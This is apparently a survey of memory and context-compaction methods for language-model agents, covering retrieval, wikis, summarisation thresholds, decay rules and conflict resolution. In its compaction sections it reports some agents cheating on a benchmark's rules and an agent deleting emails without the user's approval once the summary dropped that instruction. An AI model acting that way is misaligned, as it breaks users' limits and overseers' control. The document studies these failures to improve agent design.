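The test favors plain search because a fill-in-the-blank question repeats the wording of its source. The documents were also summaries of sessions, so they had already been curated once. Alfred and Bob say a graph can do things plain search can't, such as putting events in order or combining several sessions. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, however, having a language model extract fine-grained facts modestly improved precision but substantially worsened answers to questions that combine several pieces of evidence.

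theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, reports the opposite experience with raw logs. The writer's company sells tools for coding agents and had built a whole product on the idea that old session transcripts were valuable. After months of trying agents with and without transcript search, the company found no benefit on software tasks, and possibly some harm. The post gives no figures, though it does argue against the company's earlier product, which makes it more credible than a sales pitch.

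The explanation in the post may reconcile it with Kumar's result. The company's agents write detailed commit messages (notes attached to each code change) and documentation, and they read these before starting work. Everything worth keeping is therefore already somewhere easier to find than the transcripts, which mostly add what an earlier agent chose to leave out. Searching the log helps when it holds something that nobody wrote down elsewhere, such as, possibly, the ban on production migrations in the coding team's case.

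### Model-written wikis

Anthropic tried a more ambitious form of early curation, in which the model reads a collection of documents ahead of time and writes a wiki of linked pages organised by topic. The collection held 350,000 internal company documents, about 420 million tokens, roughly 420 times what Claude Fable 5.1 can read at once. Claude Opus 5 then answered 25 questions, and graders checked each answer against a list of criteria.

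| What the agent could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki alone | 48% |
| Search over the documents alone | 53% |
| Wiki and search together | 61% |

The wiki was the worst option by itself but improved results when combined with search. A wiki of this size must leave out most of the detail, but it probably helps search by showing the agent which projects and documents exist, and so what to search for. The sample is small, though. If the 25 questions count equally, the eight-point gain from adding the wiki to search equals two questions' worth of criteria.

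How much a wiki helps depends on the kind of question. Lorica reports that on questions about mergers, which required facts from several documents, a wiki met 87% of the criteria, compared with 73% for search alone. PyTorchKR reports no clear gain from the wiki on another task, where searching for a single document was enough to answer most of the questions. Building and maintaining a wiki takes computing time whether or not it helps, and Lorica notes that a wiki can grow larger than the documents it summarises.

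How the model lays out its pages also affects which facts are kept. In a contract-analysis task that Lorica describes, several agents updated one shared table at the same time and ended up with 41 of the 57 facts they needed. A rebuilt version with one page per contract, quoting the terms word for word, held all 57. The rebuild changed both the layout and the wording, so it's unclear which mattered more. But exact quotation lets a later search match the original words, which the fill-in-the-blank test rewarded.

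A single wiki page on databases and servers would suit the coding assistant. It could hold the prohibition, the current staging address and links to the conversations they came from. An agent that opened the page for the address would then also see the prohibition, whereas neither similarity search nor the raw log puts the two facts side by side.

### What memory benchmarks measure

Most published scores for memory systems come from tests of recall. LoCoMo, from 2024, consists of questions about long, multi-session conversations between two people. LongMemEval has 500 questions about a user's past chats with an assistant, including some where a fact has changed and some where the correct response is that the assistant doesn't know. Zhou and colleagues call both datasets chatbot-centric and object that testing only on them neglects agents that carry out complex tasks.

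In a recall test, the question makes it clear that memory is needed and usually names the subject. An agent at work has to figure out both for itself. No one will ask the coding assistant on day 8 whether it may run migrations on production, so a system that could answer that question perfectly in a test could still break the rule because it never looked it up. Recall tests also favour searching the raw log, since the answer often appears there in nearly the same words as the question.

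MemoryArena uses chains of dependent tasks to test whether an agent acts on what it remembers. Agents with near-perfect scores on LoCoMo did poorly on MemoryArena. A high recall score is therefore weak evidence that an agent will use its memory when doing tasks, although a very low one is still a bad sign.

Even in a test of action, a failed task doesn't show which step went wrong. The agent may never have stored the fact, the search may have missed it, or the model may have read it and ignored it. Zhou and colleagues make this criticism of benchmarks that score only the final result and treat the memory system as a black box. The Continual-ARC researchers avoided part of the problem by keeping the list that the harness showed at the start of each session, which let them count the 40 hits out of 154.

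But Continual-ARC makes retrieval easier than it is in practice. Each puzzle has an identifier, so an agent can store its notes under that identifier and look them up exactly. Lenton and colleagues chose this deliberately, because recognising that a new problem resembles an old one is a separate skill from remembering the solution. The coding assistant's requests have no identifiers, so it has to work out that "try out the new migration" is the kind of request to which a rule from day 1 applies.

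## Deciding when to summarise the working context

The coding assistant doesn't need to save or search for the production ban while it is still in the working context. The ban can be lost when the conversation grows too long and compaction has to discard some of it. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever a compaction discards no longer reaches the model in that session. The assistant can then recover it only from a copy kept elsewhere.

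### Fixed rules for shortening the context

A sliding window keeps the last few turns and drops everything older. It needs no model call, and a developer can work out exactly what the model's context will contain. But the assistant is certain to lose the ban, because at 50 interactions a day, a 50-turn window has dropped the day-1 message by the end of day 2. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a five-turn window on conversations of about 100,000 tokens that opened with an instruction from the user, and the window kept almost none of the instructions.

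A harness can instead ask a model for a summary every n turns. If n is 20, the assistant's week of 350 turns would produce 17 summaries. Because the schedule doesn't depend on how much text has accumulated, it triggers an unnecessary summary after 20 short thank-yous, and long test logs might overflow the context window before the next summary is due.

Most harnesses therefore count tokens. They compact when

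$$\ell(H_t) \ge \alpha L_{\max}$$

where $\ell(H_t)$ is the length of the history so far, $L_{\max}$ is the size of the context window and $\alpha$ is a fraction that the developer sets. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual setting at 90–95%. The model writes a summary of its work, and the harness starts a fresh context containing the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.

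The least disruptive rule clears old tool results, such as file contents and test logs, and leaves the conversation alone. In Salle and colleagues' version, the harness keeps about 40,000 tokens of the most recent tool output and replaces older output with a short placeholder. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (Mason, 2026) analysed 857 Claude Code sessions from a single heavy user and found that tool results made up 79.4% of the text and the user's own messages 7.9%. The harness can therefore free most of the window without removing anything the user wrote, including the production ban. If that doesn't free enough space, the harness still has to summarise.

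In September 2025 Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reported results for context editing, the company's name for this kind of clearing. On an internal set of search tasks, context editing alone improved performance by 29% over the baseline, and adding the memory tool raised the improvement to 39%. In a separate web-search test of 100 turns, context editing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish work that would otherwise have exhausted their context. Anthropic did not give the baseline score or the number of tasks.

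In October 2026 Salle and colleagues found that adding clearing to summarising brought no measurable improvement. Anthropic's earlier results were more favourable, probably because the baselines differed. Some of the agents in Anthropic's tests failed because they ran out of context, whereas Salle and colleagues' agents could always summarise and carry on.

### How much the trigger matters

Salle and colleagues kept the harness fixed (OpenCode, an open-source coding agent) and varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The agents had to reproduce the code behind research papers (PaperBench), rebuild a program by studying its behaviour (ProgramBench), or improve a small language model (PostTrainBench). The two OpenAI models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average at the lowest threshold, and twice or less at the highest.

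The threshold made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens. It did affect GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, which scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more.

They also varied the method while holding the threshold at 160,000 tokens. These are the PaperBench scores:

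| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model summarises its own context | 0.59 | 0.38 | (baseline) |
| The harness first removes the model's earlier reasoning | 0.43 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, writes the summary | 0.43 | 0.18 | No clear change |
| The harness also saves the full history to a file | No clear change | 0.24 | No clear change |

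No method reliably beat the plain summary, and a shortcut that was harmless for one model lowered another's score by up to 20 points. The drop in the last row is odd, because an extra file should do little harm. Each score comes from two runs on each of three papers, so some of these differences may be noise.

Compaction did little damage overall because the agents' code was on disk, and they could reread it after every summary. A user's instruction often exists only in the conversation, so an agent may be unable to recover it if the summary leaves it out.

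### How repeated summaries lose an instruction

Suppose the assistant's first summary reads "staging is at address A; never run migrations on production; tests pass". The second, written mostly from the first, might read "staging moved to address B; take care with production". The third might read "writing a migration for the orders table; staging is at address B". Each step looks reasonable, but on day 8 the summary no longer includes the rule against running migrations on production.

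*ConCise* (2026) puts the argument in terms of information theory. If $Z$ is a fact from an early round and $\sigma_k, \sigma_{k+1}, \ldots$ are the successive summaries, each written from the one before, then

$$I(Z;\sigma_k) \ge I(Z;\sigma_{k+1}) \ge I(Z;\sigma_{k+2}) \ge \cdots$$

where $I$ measures how much a summary reveals about $Z$. Unless the fact turns up again in later material, the amount can only stay the same or fall. The remedy that *ConCise* proposes is to write a conclusion for each round, append it to a list and never rewrite it, at the price of a list that keeps growing.

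Summaries lose some kinds of instruction faster than others. Salle and colleagues took 44 real coding sessions, extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction, and checked which ones the next summary kept. The summaries kept 81% overall, but lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what not to touch. The production ban is in the last group. If each summary lost it with that probability, independently of the others, it would remain after three summaries about one time in four ($0.632^3 \approx 0.25$).

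To prevent cheating, the ProgramBench prompt forbids copying the original program or using the internet, and requires an original implementation. The agent sees these rules once, so over a longer chain of summaries they remain in its context only if each summary repeats them.

| Summary | Rules missing, out of 3 (average) |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 |
| 10th | 1.93 |
| 15th | 2.41 |
| 30th | 2.65 |

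The summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist, but the models still dropped them. Salle and colleagues suspect that models focus their summaries on what they need to continue the task, which they can do without the prohibitions.

About 36% of the rules survived ten summaries, whereas fewer than 3% would have if each summary had kept a rule with the same 69% probability as the first. The average probably combines two kinds of run. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, while Claude Opus 4.6's omitted an average of 0.51 and never omitted all three. Whether an instruction survives therefore depends heavily on which model writes the summary.

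Some of the agents did cheat, but they started before their first compaction, so the missing rules can't have caused it. Wang and colleagues have better evidence that losing rules changes behaviour. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but to take no action until the user approved. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a neutral message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%).

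Across the wider tests, the summarisers kept 17% of the instructions on average. GPT-5.4-mini did best, but it kept anywhere from 6.7% to 98% depending on the material. The average was low partly because the set-up was hard, with the instruction placed at the start of 100,000 tokens of often unrelated text.

Summarising loses ordinary facts too. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026), Claude compressed 2,000 pharmacology facts into about 3,000 characters and, when tested on 20 of them, had lost 12. It could hardly have done better with one and a half characters per fact. The more useful result is that Claude reported the gaps and invented nothing.

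### Keeping instructions out of the summary

Summaries can lose the user's instructions, so a harness can store them separately. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message, pick out any standing instruction and add it to a list. The harness appends this list to the summary after every compaction. The list held 90% to 95% of the instructions, and the agents then complied with 93% to 96% of them, compared with about 54% when they had only the summary. Prompting the summariser to look out for instructions helped less, and in ordinary chats it preserved under 40% of them.

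*Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) tested a similar remedy over a very long run. Without it, 106 of 108 successive summaries contained none of the ten facts the experimenters were tracking. The other two summaries came after a search happened to bring the facts back into the context, and the next compaction removed them again. With the remedy, the harness put all ten facts back after each of 138 compactions.

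Both remedies keep an original outside the chain of summaries. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) argues that this matters more than the quality of any one summary. It predicts that errors stay roughly flat when the agent can recover dropped details from raw copies, but grow faster than the number of compactions when it can't, because each loss adds to the last. The stable scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 fit the first case, since the agents' files served as raw copies.

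A reminder doesn't guarantee that the agent will comply, though. When Wang and colleagues restated the inbox instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. One published summary had already described the task as deleting promotional mail and spam, which may have outweighed the reminder.

### Letting the model decide

MemGPT's harness warns the model before old messages leave the queue, but the harness still decides when they leave. Newer systems give the model some control over the timing as well.

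Mason's system, Pichay, borrows demand paging from operating systems. When a program needs data that isn't in fast memory, the system fetches that piece, called a page, from disk, and the interruption is a page fault. Pichay sits between the agent and the model's API and treats file contents as pages:

1. It removes a tool result once it is more than four user turns old and larger than 500 bytes.
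2. It leaves a marker with the file's name and size, and a note that the model can read the file again.
3. If the model does so, Pichay counts a page fault and stops removing that file unless its contents change.

Pichay starts removing content automatically at a fixed threshold of 100,000 tokens, but the model decides what to restore. Pichay gives the model tools to release files it no longer needs and to restore removed ones. Between 60,000 and 100,000 tokens, it also shows the model how full the context is so that the model can release files before automatic removal begins.

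Removing text early can save tokens because a model processes its context again on every turn. A 5,000-token file that stays for 20 turns uses 100,000 input tokens, while reading it again once uses 5,000. But Mason notes that fetching a file takes an extra model call over the whole context, and that changing earlier text invalidates the provider's cache, which otherwise makes repeated input cheaper. After one such change, the model had to reprocess about 105,000 tokens.

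Mason replayed recorded sessions and found 354 faults, where the model reopens a removed file, in 1.39 million simulated removals, a rate of 0.0254%. This almost certainly understates the problem, because in the recordings the model still had the files in its context and had little reason to open them again. In a live session of 681 turns, the model kept reopening files that Pichay had just removed, producing 659 faults in 680 removals before the session hit the API's rate limit and ended. Operating systems have the same failure, called thrashing, when a program needs more data at once than fast memory will hold. In a shorter coding session, the model reopened one of four removed files, a plan it needed throughout.

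Trimming may not hurt output quality much. Mason had models continue 18 recorded sessions, with and without old tool results, and three model judges preferred the trimmed version slightly more often (37% against 28%, with the rest tied). In two of the sessions, however, the trimmed model produced nothing because the user's next message referred to something that had been removed.

StateLM, from Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pensieve Paradigm*, lets the model choose both what to remove and when. It works through a long document in a cycle:

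1. It searches for a relevant passage.
2. It reads one chunk into its context.
3. It writes the key facts in a notebook outside the context.
4. It deletes the chunk, leaving a short stub, and searches again.

The context fills and empties repeatedly, so a model limited to 32,000 tokens can work through a document several times that long. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, first on examples from Claude Opus 4.1 and then with reinforcement learning. They kept only the examples in which Claude reached a correct answer and deleted text promptly. The table shows the share of questions each system answered correctly.

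| System | Novels (NovelQA) | Past chats (LongMemEval) | Research questions (BrowseComp-Plus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B with the text in its context | 77.9% | 54.1% | 5.5% |
| StateLM-14B, fully trained | 84.9% | 64.5% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-235B with the same tools, no memory training | 80.7% | 67.0% | 55.3% |

The gap on research questions is wide partly because the material averages 552,000 tokens, far more than the plain Qwen3-14B can read at once. Reinforcement learning added only 1.3 points on these questions for the 14B model, so most of the gain came from imitating the examples.

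Training mattered for small models. With the same tools and a detailed prompt but no training, Qwen3-14B answered at most 30% of the questions about long documents, often because its context overflowed. The much larger Qwen3-235B did about as well without this training as StateLM-14B did with it, so a strong enough model may need only the tools. StateLM still fails when its keyword search misses a paraphrase, and the stubs slowly fill the context.

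*Context Language Models* (2026) goes further and removes the special tools. The harness shows the model its own context as a file, and any edit to the file changes what the model reads next. If the model makes no edit, new text is added at the end as usual. A model could keep the line with the production ban word for word and delete everything around it, if it recognised that the line mattered.

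### Training a model to rewrite its memory

Two systems from mid-2025 established the trained approach. Both limit the model to a small memory and reward it for a correct final answer.

MemAgent, from Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MemAgent*, reads a document in chunks of 5,000 tokens. After each chunk the model writes a new memory of at most 1,024 tokens, which replaces the old one, and at the end it answers using only the question and the memory. In training, attempt $i$ at a question gets a score $R_i$ of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and every memory rewrite in that attempt receives the same credit:

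$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

where $G$ is the number of attempts. If six of eight succeed, every rewrite in a successful attempt gets +0.25 and every rewrite in a failed one gets −0.75. This is a crude solution to the credit assignment problem, since a good rewrite can sit inside a failed attempt, but such errors tend to average out over many questions.

The table gives accuracy on questions that require combining facts scattered through a long text. Both models have 14 billion parameters.

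| Length of the text in tokens | MemAgent | Qwen2.5 with a one-million-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 80.5% | 60.2% |
| 112,000 | 81.3% | 50.0% |
| 896,000 | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| 3.5 million | 71.1% | Too long to test |

At 3.5 million tokens, MemAgent had rewritten its memory about 700 times and lost less than ten points, far less than the ProgramBench rules would suggest. Much of this is due to reinforcement learning, since the same procedure without it declined substantially as texts grew longer. But MemAgent was also given the question at the start, so it could judge each sentence by whether it helped with the answer. The coding assistant can't judge a message from day 1 by whether it will help with a request that arrives on day 8.

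*MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to an agent that acts. At each turn, the model writes its reasoning and memory in one block of text, issues a search, and reads the result. It then writes a new block, and the harness erases the previous turn. Zhou, Qu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on tasks that joined two questions together and tested it on tasks of up to 16 questions. On the 16-question tasks, it answered 1.97 questions correctly on average, compared with 0.57 for Qwen2.5-14B, which has twice as many parameters. Its context peaked at about 1,040 tokens, compared with 3,840 for the larger model, and it took 8.7 seconds, compared with 29.7. The result shows that the memory stayed small without collapsing, but 1.97 out of 16 is still a poor score.

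Erasing text creates a technical problem for training. The procedure adjusts the model by comparing how probable each token is under the new parameters and under the old ones:

$$\rho_k = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_k \mid s_k)}$$

$a_k$ is the $k$-th token and $s_k$ is the text in the model's context when it generated that token. In an ordinary transcript, $s_k$ is everything before the token. If the harness has rewritten the context, the full transcript also contains passages that were erased before the token was generated, and conditioning on them would give the wrong probabilities.

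MEM1 joins all the turns into one transcript and masks, for each token, anything the harness had erased by then. MemAgent treats every rewrite as a separate conversation that begins with the old memory and the new chunk. StateLM takes a snapshot of the context each time the model edits it, and trains on a fixed number of snapshots per attempt so that long attempts don't dominate.

In 2026, researchers moved from a fixed rewriting routine toward letting the model choose its operations. StateLM can search, take notes or delete in any order, and AgeMem trains a model to summarise and filter its context alongside its long-term memory.

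### Coding models trained across compactions

At least two companies have described using such training in their products. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) calls the model the company's first to be "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction. OpenAI observed it working on a single task for more than 24 hours. The announcement doesn't explain how the training worked.

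*Training Composer for longer horizons* (Cassano and Rush, March 2026) describes how Composer, Cursor's coding model, summarises its context. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent. Composer works until it reaches a fixed number of tokens, then the harness inserts a request to summarise, and Composer continues from its own summary. One training attempt can contain several such stretches. The final reward applies to every token in the chain, including the summaries, so training discourages summaries that lose something the task needed.

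Cursor's Composer needs a prompt little longer than "Please summarize the conversation" to summarise its context. Cursor compared this with a baseline that used a carefully written prompt thousands of tokens long. Composer's summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, against more than 5,000 for the baseline, and Cassano and Rush report that the shorter summaries halved the error caused by compaction on Cursor's own benchmark of hard programming tasks. They tested triggering summarisation at 40,000 and 80,000 tokens, well below the thresholds in Salle and colleagues' experiments.

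The benchmark measures whether the code works, and Cursor gives no figure for how many of the user's instructions the summaries keep. A reward based on the final result reinforces only what the grader checks. If a training task bans touching a file but the tests never check that file, a summary that drops the ban gets the same reward as one that keeps it. To train Composer to remember the production ban, a company would have to include such prohibitions in the training tasks and penalise attempts that break them.

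## Deciding what to update and discard

The coding assistant needs to keep its record of the ban on production migrations until the team lifts the ban, but its record of the first staging address has been wrong since day 5 and should be updated or discarded. Searches will keep returning the old address if nothing ever changes the memory store, but a controller that deletes too freely will also remove the ban.

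### Expiry and forgetting curves

Under an expiry rule, the harness notes the time $t_i$ at which it stored record $i$ and deletes the record once

$$t - t_i \ge d$$

where $t$ is the current time and $d$ is a lifetime that the developer sets. If $d$ is 30 days, the harness deletes the ban on day 31. It keeps everything newer, which at 50 messages a day means about 1,500 records, most of them routine messages. It deletes the new staging address on day 35, although the address is still correct. And it does nothing about the old address on day 8, when that record is false but only a week old.

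Expiry suits information with a known lifespan, such as a one-time login code or a note that today's build is broken. It is a poor fit for standing rules, because their age doesn't affect whether they still apply.

Some systems let use extend a record's life. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, borrowed a formula from Hermann Ebbinghaus, the nineteenth-century psychologist who measured how fast people forget:

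$$R = e^{-t/S}$$

$R$ is the record's retention, $t$ is the time since the system last recalled it, and $S$ is its strength, which starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to $S$ and resets $t$ to 0, so the record then fades more slowly. *MemoryBank* is designed for companion chatbots, where some forgetting can seem natural. Zhong and colleagues call the forgetting model "highly simplified".

*Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) applies the formula with $t$ in days and deletes any record whose retention falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a record never recalled lasts 2.3 days, and one recalled twice lasts 6.9. Either way, the ban would be deleted within a week. The tests of that system didn't simulate the passage of time, so its scores are no evidence that forgetting helps.

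Other designers chose very different decay rates. *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (2026) gives records a half-life of about 29 days and removes them after a set lifetime unless the system has consolidated them. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood, 2026) measures time in conversation turns and uses different decay rates for different types of record. The table shows how long an unused record takes to fall to a tenth of its starting score.

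| System | Type of record | Time to fall to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* | All | 2.3 days |
| *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* | Awaiting consolidation | 96 days |
| Edogun and colleagues | Passing states | About 3 turns |
| Edogun and colleagues | Current context | 46 turns |
| Edogun and colleagues | Core facts about the user | Never |

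At 50 turns a day, 46 turns is less than one day, so the slowest of these decay rates is about a hundred times slower than the rate another system applies to ordinary facts. Exempting core facts from decay would protect the ban only if something classifies the ban as a core fact when the harness stores it. Edogun and colleagues call the exemption a policy decision, not a measurement.

How often a record is used is also a poor guide to its value. The team may ask about test results every day and about production migrations once a month, so the routine records gain strength while the ban fades. *MemoryBank*'s rule also makes a false record, such as the old staging address, last longer each time the assistant retrieves it, because the rule counts recalls without checking whether the record is correct.

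### Hiding a record instead of deleting it

A system can demote a record instead of deleting it. When a record's decay score falls below 0.1, Edogun and colleagues' system moves it from a working tier to an archive. At first the system searched the archive only if the working tier returned nothing convincing, but this check never usefully triggered, so they removed it. The system now searches both tiers for every question, so demotion does little to hide a record. When the system used the decay score to rank search results, the rate at which it could reach the answer fell by 5.3 points.

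Oblivion, from Rana, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Oblivion*, never deletes anything from its permanent store. It groups records into clusters by topic and computes how accessible each cluster $c$ is at turn $t$:

$$R_t(c) = \exp\left(-\frac{n_t(c)}{S_t(c)}\right), \qquad S_t(c) = \big(U_t(c) + F_t(c) + \epsilon\big)\,T$$

Here $n_t(c)$ is the number of turns since the agent last used the cluster. $U_t(c)$ measures how useful the cluster has been and $F_t(c)$ how often the agent uses it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and the developer sets $T$, the decay temperature. If usefulness and frequency are both 0.5 and $T$ is 10, accessibility falls to 0.05 after 30 turns without use, and one new use restores it. A cluster with low accessibility ranks lower in retrieval, and its records are the first to leave the small buffer that the model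 reads from.

Before searching, Oblivion also uses a language model's judgment and a comparison of embeddings to check whether the buffer already holds enough to answer. After each response, a language model identifies which records the response drew on, and only those gain strength. This avoids strengthening irrelevant records that a search returned, but an outdated address used in the answer would still gain strength.

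With GPT-4.1-mini, Oblivion answered 90.6% of LongMemEval's questions correctly, compared with 89.0% for a well-tuned search without decay. On the longest version of GoodAI LTM, a benchmark of extended conversations with interleaved tasks, it solved 6.70 of 11 scenarios, compared with 6.42 for a model that received as much of the full history as would fit. Oblivion cost $9.40 instead of $35.20 but took a third longer.

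It is unclear how much of this comes from decay, because Rana and colleagues' ablation tests removed layers of the memory hierarchy but kept the decay. The formula also needs tuning for each task. With $T$ at 1 or 3, retention fell to almost nothing, and at 50 the buffer filled with records that never faded.

Hiding a record does not satisfy a request to delete it. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that a faded record remains in the store, where the right query can still find it. Deleting the record may not be enough either, because an earlier summary can still contain the fact.

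### When a fact changes

The usual fixed rule for changed facts is "last write wins". The harness stores each fact under a key, such as "staging address", and a new value replaces the old one. On day 5 it would overwrite address A with address B, and every later search would return B. The rule needs no model and makes clear which value is current.

It fails when nobody announces the change. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) ran a simple program through sequences of 160 tasks, where it had to pick the right tool for each one and saved what worked. Partway through, the correct tool changed without notice, so the saved advice became wrong. They also tested the methods on MemoryAgentBench, where a language model answers questions about facts that the text states and later revises. The first two columns of the table give the success rate while the saved advice was wrong, and the third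 gives the share of correct answers on MemoryAgentBench.

| Memory | Unannounced change | Same, with real files and tools | Change stated outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.298 | Not tested |
| Append-only (keeps every record in use) | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.583 |
| Last write wins | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.890 |
| Clear memory after a failure | 0.796 | 0.771 | 0.580 |
| TEPA | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.890 |

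During the unannounced change, both append-only memory and last write wins did worse than no memory. Last write wins did no better than append-only because it saved only successes in this experiment, so it saved nothing while the program kept trying the old tool and failing. When the text stated the new fact, last write wins did as well as TEPA.

TEPA's remedy is to count failures as evidence against a record. It keeps two numbers for each one: $s$, how often later results supported it, and $f$, how often they contradicted it. It then estimates the chance that the record still holds:

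$$q = \frac{s + 1}{s + f + 2}$$

TEPA withdraws a record if $q$ drops below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if its recent success rate drops below 0.34 after at least three outcomes. The second test matters most after a sudden change, since a record with 40 successes would need 95 failures before $q$ fell below 0.3. Withdrawn records go to an archive that searches skip but developers can inspect. Switching off the withdrawal step lowered the score from 0.950 to 0.211.

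If a developer tells the coding assistant that staging has moved, a last-write-wins rule is enough. If the assistant learns of the move only from failed connections to address A, it needs something like TEPA's count of failures.

The size of TEPA's advantage depends on the artificial set-up. The program that chose the tools was not a language model, and a capable model might abandon a tool after a few failures regardless of its notes. The keys also contained no errors, and TEPA's score fell to 0.777 when Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues corrupted 20% of them. On the longest version of MemoryAgentBench, TEPA answered nothing correctly, while append-only memory scored 0.350. In a separate test on changing user preferences, TEPA matched having no memory (0.910 overall), so it removed the harm memory caused but did not make memory useful.

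### Contradictions that are not replacements

Suppose that on day 6 a developer writes, "Run the orders migration on production tonight." Storing this message under the same key as the ban would overwrite the ban, although the developer meant to make a single exception. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) separates three situations that a rule of always keeping the newest record treats alike: a newer state replaces an older one, a user corrects a mistake, or two statements that seem to conflict are both valid in different contexts. The developer's message is the third kind, so the agent should keep both records.

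Code can reduce such errors by leaving some disputed facts unresolved. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a resolver that does this without a language model. It made 67.8% fewer incorrect overwrites than last write wins on a question-answering benchmark and 45.3% fewer on a synthetic memory benchmark. Some of that improvement comes from settling fewer cases. Among the cases it did settle, accuracy rose significantly only on the synthetic benchmark.

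A harness can also keep every version and choose among them when a question arrives. In *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026), a model first lists the candidate facts from the search results, and a separate step then applies the rule "take the latest". With the same search results, this split raised accuracy on single-fact questions by 10.8 points on average. Having code apply the rule instead of a model made a difference of only 2.0 points. The method brought no gain on LongMemEval. It also needs explicit version information, which is a good reason for the coding assistant to save the date with every record. The harness can do this without a model.

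### Letting a model choose the operation

Once Mem0 has extracted its facts, a language model decides what to do with each one. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe three steps:

1. The harness retrieves the ten stored records most similar to the new fact.
2. A model reads the new fact beside those ten and picks an operation. It can add a new record, update an existing one with further detail, delete one that the new fact contradicts, or change nothing.
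3. The harness carries out the choice.

On day 5, a search based on "staging has moved to address B" should return "staging is at address A", and the model can remove the old record. It can also recognise that "run the orders migration tonight" is an exception to the ban, which a rule based on keys can't. But the model gets only the ten records that the search returns, so if the ban isn't among them, it will store the exception without taking the ban into account.

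The model can also pick the wrong operation. A variant of Mem0 that stores facts as a graph limits the damage by marking an outdated relation as invalid instead of removing it, so a developer can still see what the system used to store. Developers can also train the model to choose operations. According to the survey *Deep Research* (2025), Memory-R1 uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to delete.

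Running a model on every fact wastes compute when most facts conflict with nothing. Engram, the memory system in *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026), first tries rules that need little compute and passes only ambiguous conflicts to a model. It runs no language model when a message arrives, so saving takes under 50 milliseconds, and it looks for conflicts later in the background.

### Consolidation between sessions

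Consolidation takes this delay further by revising the store after a session has ended, when no user is waiting. Anthropic launched its version, dreaming, as a research preview in May 2026. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process that reads past sessions and memory stores, looks for patterns and reorganises the notes. Claude therefore decides what to change, at times set by a schedule. The developer chooses whether the changes take effect automatically or wait for a person to approve them.

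A model that reads many sessions together can find things that no single session shows, such as three developers each correcting the assistant on the same point, or the store holding both staging addresses. But a model told to tidy up may delete too much. The benchmark *DyadMem* (2026) uses a cautious prompt that lets the model delete only records that newer ones supersede, correct, contradict or absorb, or that the user asked it to forget. The model must keep exceptions that still hold, and is told to prefer making no change when the evidence doesn't justify one. Under these rules the production ban should survive, since nothing in the following week contradicts it.

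Anthropic reports that task completion rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, a legal software company, after its agents began using dreaming. The announcement doesn't give the starting rate, but it must have been about one task in six or lower. Kumar, by contrast, found no benefit from consolidation with strong models.

A scheduled process leaves outdated information in use until its next run. If consolidation runs once a week, on day 7, the assistant keeps using the old staging address for two days after the move. Merging duplicates and drawing general lessons can wait for the schedule, but the assistant should immediately make any correction that affects its next action.

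### Thirteen systems under orders to forget

*Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (Yang, 2026) compares how well different memory systems carry out an instruction to forget. In each of 385 adversarial cases, a script stores a few facts, issues one or more commands and then searches the store. "Supersede" replaces an old fact with a new one, "release" withdraws a fact from search results, and "purge" permanently erases whatever matches an identifier. A system passes a case if its top ten results contain the text that should survive and none of the text that should be gone.

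The thirteen configurations differ mainly in where they use a language model. Six don't use one. In four, a model processes each fact as the system stores it, for instance by adding tags or building a graph. In the other three, Yang added a model call that runs when a forget command arrives. The model reads the command and the matching records, then returns a short plan of what to change.

The table gives pass rates for four of the thirteen. Lethe is Yang's own system, and A-MEM is a note-taking system in which a model tags each note.

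| What makes the case hard | Code only (Lethe) | Model at write time (A-MEM) | Model at write time (Mem0) | Model at the forget command (Lethe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text to remove also occurs in an unrelated record | 92% | 100%* | 67% | 100% |
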